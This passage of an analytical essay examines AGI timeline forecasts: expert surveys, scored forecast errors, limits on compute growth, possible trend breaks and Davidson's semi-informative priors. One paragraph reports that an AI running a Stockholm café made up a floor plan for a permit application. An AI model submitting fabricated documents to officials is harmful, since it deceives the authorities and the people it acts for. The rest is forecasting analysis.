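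Taken at face value, these answers mean that the panel already expects the trend to slow. A slowdown that made compute-based forecasts far too early might then have little effect on the accuracy of the panel's forecasts. But the rates come from group medians, and individual panellists may never have compared their two answers. People also often give a cautious round date for anything more than a year or two away without having a slowdown in mind.

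AI Impacts' survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar check. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the gap to human-level performance it had closed in that time. An area that closed a fifth of the gap in five years would close all of it in 25 at the same pace. This calculation gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents were asked directly about machines that outperform workers at every task. Sixty percent of respondents also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, so extending the acceleration would have given an even earlier date. Respondents' direct forecasts therefore assumed slower progress than they had recently seen, although human-level performance in one area is an easier target than outperforming people at everything.

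Grace and colleagues also compare forecasts based on judgement with forecasts based on explicit models. The judgement-based medians they list for human-level or transformative AI mostly fall between 2031 and 2060, whereas the model-based forecasts range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. They suggest that people forecasting by judgement may have focused on recent progress in machine learning. If so, that progress would be a shared influence on their forecasts, even among people who have never thought about scaling laws.

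### How much researchers think hardware mattered

The surveys also asked researchers what had driven progress. Respondents in 2023 estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade under one of five changes: less researcher effort, a smaller fall in the cost of computing, less work on training data, less funding or less progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the differences were modest, and they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues concluded that the answers were evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

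The survey's design makes that conclusion hard to accept in full. Respondents imagined half as much of most inputs as there had really been, but for computing costs they imagined a fall half as large on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of a calculation had really fallen a hundredfold, the imagined fall would be tenfold, leaving each calculation ten times as expensive as it really became. That is a bigger change than halving the number of researchers, which may partly explain why computing costs ranked first.

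However, the list splits growth in computing power into two inputs, funding and the falling cost of computing. Someone who thought computing power was the main cause of progress might have given a moderate answer to each. The inputs also affect one another, since work on algorithms needs computing power for experiments.

The question was about the past, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of the many respondents who answered 0 or 100 percent misunderstood it. Still, the answers are the most direct evidence available of what researchers think progress depends on. They suggest that most respondents would expect slower hardware improvement to delay AI, and few would expect it to stop AI.

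### Experts who doubt that scaling is enough

In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The figure appears in a forum post whose main point is that, even after GPT-4, AI researchers did not forecast a 50 percent chance of human-level AI until mid-century or later.

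Forecasts from experts who doubt that scaling will produce AGI are a serious problem for the claim that all timelines depend on it. An expert who holds this doubt but expects AGI in 2050 must be counting on something else, presumably new ideas. If the returns on larger models fell sharply, that expert would have predicted it.

The effect differs between early and late dates, because researchers who call scaling "unlikely" to be enough still give it some chance. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 25 percent chance of being enough. If it is, the researcher puts the chance of AGI at 60 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2060. If new ideas are needed, those chances are 10 and 50 percent.

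| | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Present forecast | 22.5% | 60% |
| After learning that scaling is not enough | 10% | 50% |

A failure of scaling more than halves the chance of an early arrival but lowers the chance of a later arrival by only ten percentage points. A survey median in the 2040s could therefore remain plausible after a failure that made a forecast for the early 2030s implausible, even if the same people had made both.

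Someone who doubts that scaling is enough may still think it is necessary, because new ideas may need large computers for testing and use. A researcher could reject the returns premise for present methods and still rely on the input premise, or on a demanding version of the algorithm premise in which researchers soon find something better than today's language models. We can't tell from the 76 percent figure, which counts experts who reject one route to AGI, how many would change their dates if computing power stopped growing.

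AAAI and AI Impacts surveyed different samples, so no one can match the two sets of answers person by person. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have had only larger language models in mind, while others may have included reasoning models and agents, which improved a great deal after the survey.

Opinions also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies, although 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. People in industry were less likely to answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their share of respondents was 61 percent of their share of non-respondents.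 The survey may therefore underrepresent people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

Belief in such a feedback loop does not seem to explain the 13-year shift in forecast dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median respondent in both surveys, and in 2016, gave the same answer, "about even", when asked about the chance that AI research by AI would speed up technology more than tenfold within five years.

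### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

If forecasters share a premise, they should err in the same direction. In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and included his own answers, which were usually more optimistic than the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
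| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
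| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Experts were not as far behind as superforecasters and the public. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever company leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

The time-horizon forecasts went out of date especially fast. On May 8, while LEAP's survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was already close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.

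Scoring forecasts before their deadline favors finding the ones that were too low. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already be shown to be too low if AI had passed it, but a forecast that was too high could not fail until December 31. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But timing can't account for the largest errors, since AI passed Todd's end-of-2026 scores on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro a full year early.

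The six misses are also not independent evidence, because one unexpected acceleration in AI progress could have caused most of them. Better models score higher in mathematics and programming, have longer time horizons and bring in more revenue.

### Premise, caution or copying

Todd's account of his mistakes suggests that his forecasts were too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the two, but AI progress continued at the faster rate.

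METR's rates show how large an error such a compromise can cause. Over 18 months, a horizon that doubles every 196 days (the rate since 2019) grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days (the rate since 2024) grows about 71-fold. A forecaster who expects a number of doublings halfway between the two predicts 22-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of three if the faster trend holds. A forecaster can make this error while expecting AI to keep improving, simply by doubting that it will continue at its newest and fastest rate.

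This kind of caution is reasonable for one person, but in a group it produces correlated errors, much as a shared premise would. Everyone sees the same two trends and faces the same choice, so their forecasts will all be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if even the slow one fails.

Todd also admits to misreading test scores. On a trend that doubles each year, going from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it more like going from 10 to 12. Anyone who thinks in percentage points will underestimate progress on almost any new benchmark, whatever they believe about computing power. This could plausibly explain the public's errors, though Todd's only evidence is his own experience.

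Copying seems the least likely of the three. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. People who had copied one another would disagree less. The forecasters could still have relied on the same public graphs, which would pull their medians together without any copying. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the time horizon at the end of 2026 differed by only six minutes.

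Caution doesn't fully explain the errors either. The AI Futures Project expected an explosive acceleration, but its *AI 2027* scenario still underestimated the largest company's revenue. The errors were widely shared, but company leaders were the one group that erred in the other direction. They knew about unreleased models, which could have made them more accurate, but they also had products to sell, which could have made them more optimistic.

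### From test scores to AGI dates

The mathematics forecasts give some reason to suspect that forecasters also expect AGI too late. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

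But researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the pace. Their 2023 answers put a solution to such a problem in 2050, three years after machines would outperform people at every task and about 20 years after AI would write a bestselling novel. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress overall, all their dates should move earlier, but if they overestimated how hard mathematics is for AI, the other dates could stay where they are.

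The difference matters most for definitions that require AI to do everything, because the date then depends on the slowest task. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house. Faster progress in mathematics doesn't bring that closer unless it also speeds up robotics. Metaculus' general AI question also requires robotics, while LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

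Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be accurate about slower-moving economic effects over the same 18 months. Most definitions of AGI tie it to economically valuable work, so it is not obvious which of these records is the better guide for forecasting it.

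## How the trends could break and what each break would do

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, but the next surprise could be a slowdown. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. Each has a precedent in another technology. Airliners stopped getting faster after about 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing sped up.

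A break in the trend would not usually falsify an AI timeline forecast that is stated as a probability distribution. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035 also gives it a 40 percent chance of taking longer, so its absence in 2036 would not refute the forecast. It would, however, be evidence in favour of more cautious forecasters. If a rival had given a 20 percent chance, and so an 80 percent chance of a longer wait, the odds would shift towards the rival by a factor of two.

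A slowdown usually delays a milestone, and the delay depends on how much progress is still needed when growth slows. A break after AI has reached the milestone doesn't delay it, so an end to growth in computing power in 2031 wouldn't affect a forecast of an automated coder in 2028.

### Slower growth in computing power

Several quantities go by the name of "AI compute", and Epoch AI's estimates of their growth differ:

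| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world | 3.3-fold since 2022 |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | About 4-fold in 2024 and 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | About 3.3-fold since August 2024 |
| Largest training runs for language models | 5-fold since 2020 |

The world total is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate follows that of sales with a delay. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which still raises Epoch AI's average growth rate for the total. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will gradually fall towards the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

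One company can outgrow the total for as long as its share can rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20 percent and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

20% × (4/3)^2.4 ≈ 40%
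20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

Within about five years they would have almost no room left to outgrow the industry.

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but part of that growth came from sources that will run out. The compute used in a training run can grow faster than the company's total computing power if the company gives the run more of its chips or more time. Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Without the longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would have been about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that probably don't make economic sense.

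The supply of chips has a similar problem. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a quick estimate written in two hours, splits the yearly growth in computing power into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new chip plants) × 1.8 (production diverted from other devices) ≈ 3

AI's share of the most advanced chip production can't exceed 100 percent. The post projects that AI's share of one leading manufacturing process will rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027, after which this source of growth will begin to run out. The other two factors alone would give only 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. New plants can't easily fill the gap before 2030 because they need lithography machines that are extremely hard to make. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Wiblin says the number of these machines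 is growing by about 20 percent a year. Other inputs can run short too. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

### Lead times, power and money

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times would slow investment. Since nobody knows what the returns will be, investors are unlikely to multiply their spending a thousandfold at once. They will more probably increase it in steps of about ten and look at the results before paying for the next step. But bigger projects take longer to finish:

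| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

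Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in

ln(1,000/15) / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

or around 2030. Because each round of investment waits for the one before, the delays add up, and Epoch AI's estimate with longer lead times was 2035. It expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as companies gave them more of their chips.

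So far, spending has sped up instead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That doesn't refute the argument, because the longest delays begin at $300 billion and neither company is close to spending that much yet. Lead times can also shrink. The Colossus 1 data centre took 122 days to build, and Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as fast as it expected.

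Plans for the largest AI data centers suggest a pause in the growth of their computing power, though perhaps a short one. Epoch AI measures each site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. The largest on its list, Colossus 2, is at about 1.1 million, and no bigger site appears until October 2027. On the trend since 2024, the largest site would have passed 3 million by then. Meta's Hyperion site is due to raise the record to 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the trend. Sites missing from the list may fill the gap, since the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

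Electricity looks less likely to stop growth this decade. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and think American construction plans can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Local opposition could change that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November.

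Money may be a tighter limit than physical feasibility. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, exceeding GPT-4's compute by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. A later study, summarized in Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, also found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck. Companies may still be unwilling to pay for such runs. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending on AI was $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasts for 2027 exceed $1 trillion. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep up fourfold growth. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8 percent of the world's present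 output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

If spending stopped rising, the world's computing power would still grow. Suppose it tripled over the past year, adding 2 units to reach 3. If spending then stays constant and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the next three years add 2.8, 3.9 and 5.5 units, so the total grows 1.9-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, even if the leading companies can no longer grow faster than the industry.

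### A shortage of chips for customers

Lack of demand is not the present problem. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's latest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, which are common with coding agents. Potential demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and it seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold.

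These figures are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce today's tokens, and because better software lets smaller models do the same work. Prices do suggest a shortage. The cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Wiblin.

A shortage gives investors a reason to build more, but it also takes chips away from research. The blog post on the price of compute cites an estimate that serving customers took a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and guesses that the share is now at least half. If a company's total compute tripled in each of two years while the share left for research fell from 75 to 50 percent, its research compute would grow by

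9 × 0.50/0.75 = 6

or about 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. A forecaster who tracked only the company's total would miss this.

The effect on a forecast also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose growth in training compute falls from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, and a milestone was five years away at the earlier rate. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the wait becomes 6.8 years. If they slow in proportion to compute, it becomes 10.6 years. Whitfill and colleagues made the second assumption when they derived delays of several years from OpenAI's plans.

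### Falling returns to scale

Computing power could also keep growing but improve models less, for example if developers run out of new data. In the scaling law behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach, part of a model's error shrinks only as developers add data, so without new data that part stops shrinking, however large the model becomes.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, and say that developers already train on nearly that much. Video could provide 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, although a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such checks, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. A data shortage might therefore slow progress on open-ended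 work well before it showed up in mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Financial returns can fall before technical ones do. OpenAI discontinued its large model GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws. An expert panel for Stanford University's AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short, that compute for the leading models costs too much, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel expects future progress to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

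Anthropic's sales suggest the opposite. According to Wiblin, its revenue reached a yearly rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and its gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in a year. Gross margin leaves out the cost of research and training, so running models can be very profitable while the industry still loses money. Investors who expect the industry to become profitable will keep paying for larger models, and they might not notice at first if the returns premise failed technically.

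### Pretraining in 2024 and 2025

Something like this break seemed to happen recently in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. By 2025, developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and the results disappointed many observers. Developers increasingly turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which use more computing power to work through each question.

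AI capabilities rose faster than before on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Wiblin says GPT-5, released in August 2025, was exactly on the existing capability trend, although the public saw it as a flop.

The kinds of forecast reacted differently:

- Compute models had little reason to change. As far as outsiders could tell, training compute was still growing, and most of these models don't distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning.
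- Extrapolated benchmarks and time horizons gave earlier dates, especially for forecasters who used only the newest data.
- The Metaculus median for general AI moved *later* during 2025, then came partly back in early 2026.
- Expert surveys were too infrequent to register the episode.

Individual forecasters also became more cautious. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Progress on METR's tasks that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical average, but without a large jump, and a single improvement could have caused the faster pace. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 led many programmers to believe that AI agents had become useful. Wiblin had made a video in January about why timelines were lengthening, but by July 2026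 he had shortened his own by about a year.

Wiblin had also worried that models were improving mainly because more was being spent on each answer, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. He dropped much of this concern after Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks. Models produced far longer chains of reasoning, but largely because they were doing longer tasks. The cost of a successfully completed task stayed at around 3 percent of what a person would charge.

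Scaling therefore continued in a different form, and larger pretraining runs still seem to help. Wiblin believes that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos from scratch as its largest model yet, with perhaps five times as many parameters as the previous generation. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the model delivered about six months of progress in three months. Anthropic has not confirmed the model's size, so attributing this progress to scale is partly guesswork.

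Developers had an alternative ready in 2024 because they had put so little computing power into reinforcement learning until then. They may not have one next time. The episode also shows that "scaling continues" is too vague to test. In 2025, larger pretraining runs were disappointing, but the trend held if scaling meant all uses of computing power. Forecasters need to define scaling beforehand, since otherwise any new technique can count as more of it.

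### Benchmarks that part from real work

In this break, test scores keep rising at the old rate but stop indicating progress towards AGI. The gap in Naam's data between models' test scores and their performance on companies' own tasks may be an early sign. Another possible sign came in November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index.

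Wiblin compares several tests that differ in how closely they resemble a job. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, though they may have favoured AI answers. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, the best models made about $10,000, while the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which gives models a month of messy office work, Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3 percent of the time.

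Researchers at Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and dealt with Swedish officials. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. New cafés run by people often fail too, so the loss is weak evidence about how far the AI is behind human managers.

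All of this shows that models do worse on messy work than on tidy tasks but, like Naam's data, it doesn't settle whether the gap is growing. Models are improving at messy work, but Wiblin knows of no test that can compare that rate of improvement with the rate on tidy tasks. If models improve at messy work half as fast, a milestone that seems four years away based on test scores is eight years away, and forecasters couldn't detect the delay from the scores.

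### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could slow AI on purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. The company could still use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. It would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

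In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. They estimate roughly that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI accelerates rapidly, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If the company's total compute grows threefold a year, its capped research compute returns to the old level after

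ln(64/15) / ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years

Growth then continues at the old rate from a later start, so a fixed cap delays near and distant milestones by about the same amount. If chip supply had already slowed growth to 1.7-fold, the same cap would delay them by about 2.8 years. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

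Support for a slowdown has grown. Wiblin reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools to manage the speed of development. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they want to be able to coordinate a pause. That doesn't mean they would pause, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

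Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's current ones, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A pause would break that assumption, so it would not show that the forecasts were wrong. But anyone who had read them as unconditional predictions would have expected AGI too soon.

### Acceleration

A speed-up in AI progress is the break with the strongest recent evidence, because METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. That would require a threefold speed-up, more than the doubling METR found at one company. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters.

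A single jump has a much smaller effect than a lasting change of pace. If a new model arrives three months ahead of the trend and progress then returns to its old rate, every later milestone comes three months sooner. If the pace doubles permanently, a milestone six years away comes three years sooner. In July, Wiblin thought Mythos had caused a single jump, because progress seemed to return to normal in the following two months. METR's later assessment, based on more data, suggests a lasting change.

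Whether an acceleration in AI progress could continue without more hardware depends on how much AI can speed up its own development by doing AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that this feedback could sustain the acceleration. An acceleration could also ease some of the other limits, because more capable AI would earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips, though building the machines that make the chips would take time.

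### Each method against each break

The table shows how a break in a trend would affect each kind of forecast once the break appeared in the evidence that forecast usually relies on. "Uninformative" means the break would not appear in that evidence, so the forecast would stay the same and become less accurate.

| Break | Compute models | Extrapolated benchmarks and time horizons | Crowds and expert surveys |
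|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in computing power | **Delayed.** Growth is an input, so lowering it lengthens the wait. | **Delayed.** The line bends only after weaker models appear, so the change comes late. | **Little changed.** Many respondents already give dates that imply slower progress. |
| Falling returns to scale | **Uninformative.** Compute still approaches a requirement that is now too low, until someone re-estimates it. | **Delayed.** Scores rise more slowly. | **Delayed.** Early dates move most, because experts who doubted scaling expected this. |
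| Benchmarks part from real work | **Uninformative** if test scores set the requirement. Revenue could give a warning. | **Uninformative.** The line continues as before. | **Delayed** if people notice the gap at work, unless the question itself depends on tests. |
| Deliberate slowdown | **Delayed** if the modeller adds the limit. Forecasts that exclude such policies stay the same. | **Delayed**, but only after the slowdown affects new models. | **Delayed.** People can respond as soon as they hear of the policy. |
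| Acceleration | **Brought forward** if the model includes faster algorithmic progress. | **Brought forward**, most of all when the forecaster uses recent years. | **Brought forward**, but probably by too little, as in the past 18 months. |

These are the usual effects, but timing can reverse some of them. A stall in 2029 would barely affect any forecast for 2028. Crowd forecasters may also respond to a break that hasn't happened, as those on Metaculus perhaps did in 2025.

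Every break in the table would noticeably change the forecasts from at least one method, and no method is protected against all of them. But a break often affects the methods differently. If returns to scale fell, the benchmark scores used for extrapolation would rise more slowly while an unrevised compute model kept its old date, and the growing gap between the two forecasts would be a warning. For someone who relies on models and graphs, the most dangerous break is the one where benchmark scores stop tracking real work, because both could keep giving the same date after it had become wrong.

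### Why a slowdown around 2030 creates a long tail

Several limits on computing power seem likely to take effect between 2027 and the early 2030s. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which developers could no longer grow by diverting production from phones and computers. Timelines that account for these limits give high odds of advanced AI in the next few years, then lower odds per year over a long period.

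Slower growth in effective compute would lower the chance of AGI arriving in any given year. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, but each year of growth takes developers past some of the amounts that might be enough. If growth slows, they pass fewer of those amounts each year.

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude above the level at the end of 2026. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until the end of 2030, which gives AGI a 1 in 12 chance of arriving each year, or about 8 percent. If growth then halves, the yearly chance falls to about 4 percent:

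| Growth after 2030 | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same rate | 33% | 75% | 100% | End of 2032 |
| Falls by half | 33% | 54% | 75% | End of 2034 |
| Falls by three-quarters | 33% | 44% | 54% | End of 2038 |

The chance of AGI by 2030 is the same in every row, because the slowdown hasn't begun by then. The median moves by two to six years, and later dates move much more. In the second row, effective compute would not cover the whole range until the end of 2046, instead of in 2038 if growth had continued.

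The even spread is only an illustration. Forecasters who think the requirement is close will put even more of their probability before 2030, and those who think it is distant will have a longer tail. If forecasters are unsure when growth will slow, the yearly chance will fall more gradually. An acceleration before 2030 could remove most of the tail, while a halt in algorithmic progress would lengthen it.

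The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the automated coder include a long tail of later dates. All three medians were January 2030 or earlier, but the latest 90th-percentile date was 2070.

On this view, reaching 2031 without AGI would rule out the lowest requirements, and developers would be approaching the rest more slowly. In the example with half the growth, eight orders of magnitude would remain at the end of 2030, and the median wait would be eight years, the same as at the end of 2026.

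## Estimates that do not assume scaling

Forecasters would have to redo most AI timelines if computing power stopped growing. A few estimates would hardly change, because they rely on neither computing power nor test scores. These estimates are all rough, but they could help forecasters judge the chance of AGI if scaling fails, which other methods estimate least well.

### AI as a research project that has not yet succeeded

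By the usual account, AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956, and human-level AI has been one of its aims ever since. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone could reasonably predict about when AGI will arrive, knowing little more than that history and the fact that nobody has built it yet. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

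In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. The forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over p before any trials, which is proportional to

(1 − p)^(m−2)

The average value of p under this prior is 1/m, so m = 300 means that the first year had a 1 in 300 chance of success. Each failure has probability 1 − p, so n failures multiply the prior by (1 − p)^n. The new distribution has the same form as the old one, with n + m in place of m. The chance of success in the next trial is therefore

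1/(n + m)

The next trial fails with probability (n + m − 1)/(n + m), the one after that with probability (n + m)/(n + m + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, most of the terms cancel. The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k/(n + m + k − 1)

Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020. With m = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was

16/(64 + 300 + 15) ≈ 4.2%

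Laplace's classic rule for such problems sets m = 2, which gives 20 percent. But it also implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year, which Davidson considers absurd.

To estimate the chance that AI research would produce AGI in its first year, Davidson looked at other ambitious projects. Eleven research efforts that reached their goals took a median of 75 years, although that list leaves out the failures. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Davidson calls all these comparisons weak and prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

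Other versions count something else as a trial:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total years of work by AI researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Only the calendar-year version of Davidson's estimate does not assume scaling. The researcher version gives a higher chance because Davidson assumed that the AI workforce would grow 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general, so each year contains more trials. In the compute version, one typical set of inputs gives a 7 percent chance by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and changing only that cost to $100 billion raises the chance to 13 percent.

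The cheaper of those paths implies that training compute grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Epoch AI's figures show that it has already grown about 10,000-fold. Davidson's overall estimate gives 60 percent of its initial weight to the researcher and compute versions, so its probabilities of 8 percent for 2036 and 20 percent for 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent) both partly assume scaling.

The calendar-year version avoids all four premises, but it leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to the goal. By the end of 2026, six more years had passed without AGI, which lowered the chance for the next year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/379, or 2.6 percent, and it would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson thought in 2021 that leaving out this evidence made the near-term figures too high, since AI was then so far from AGI, but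 today it probably makes them too low.

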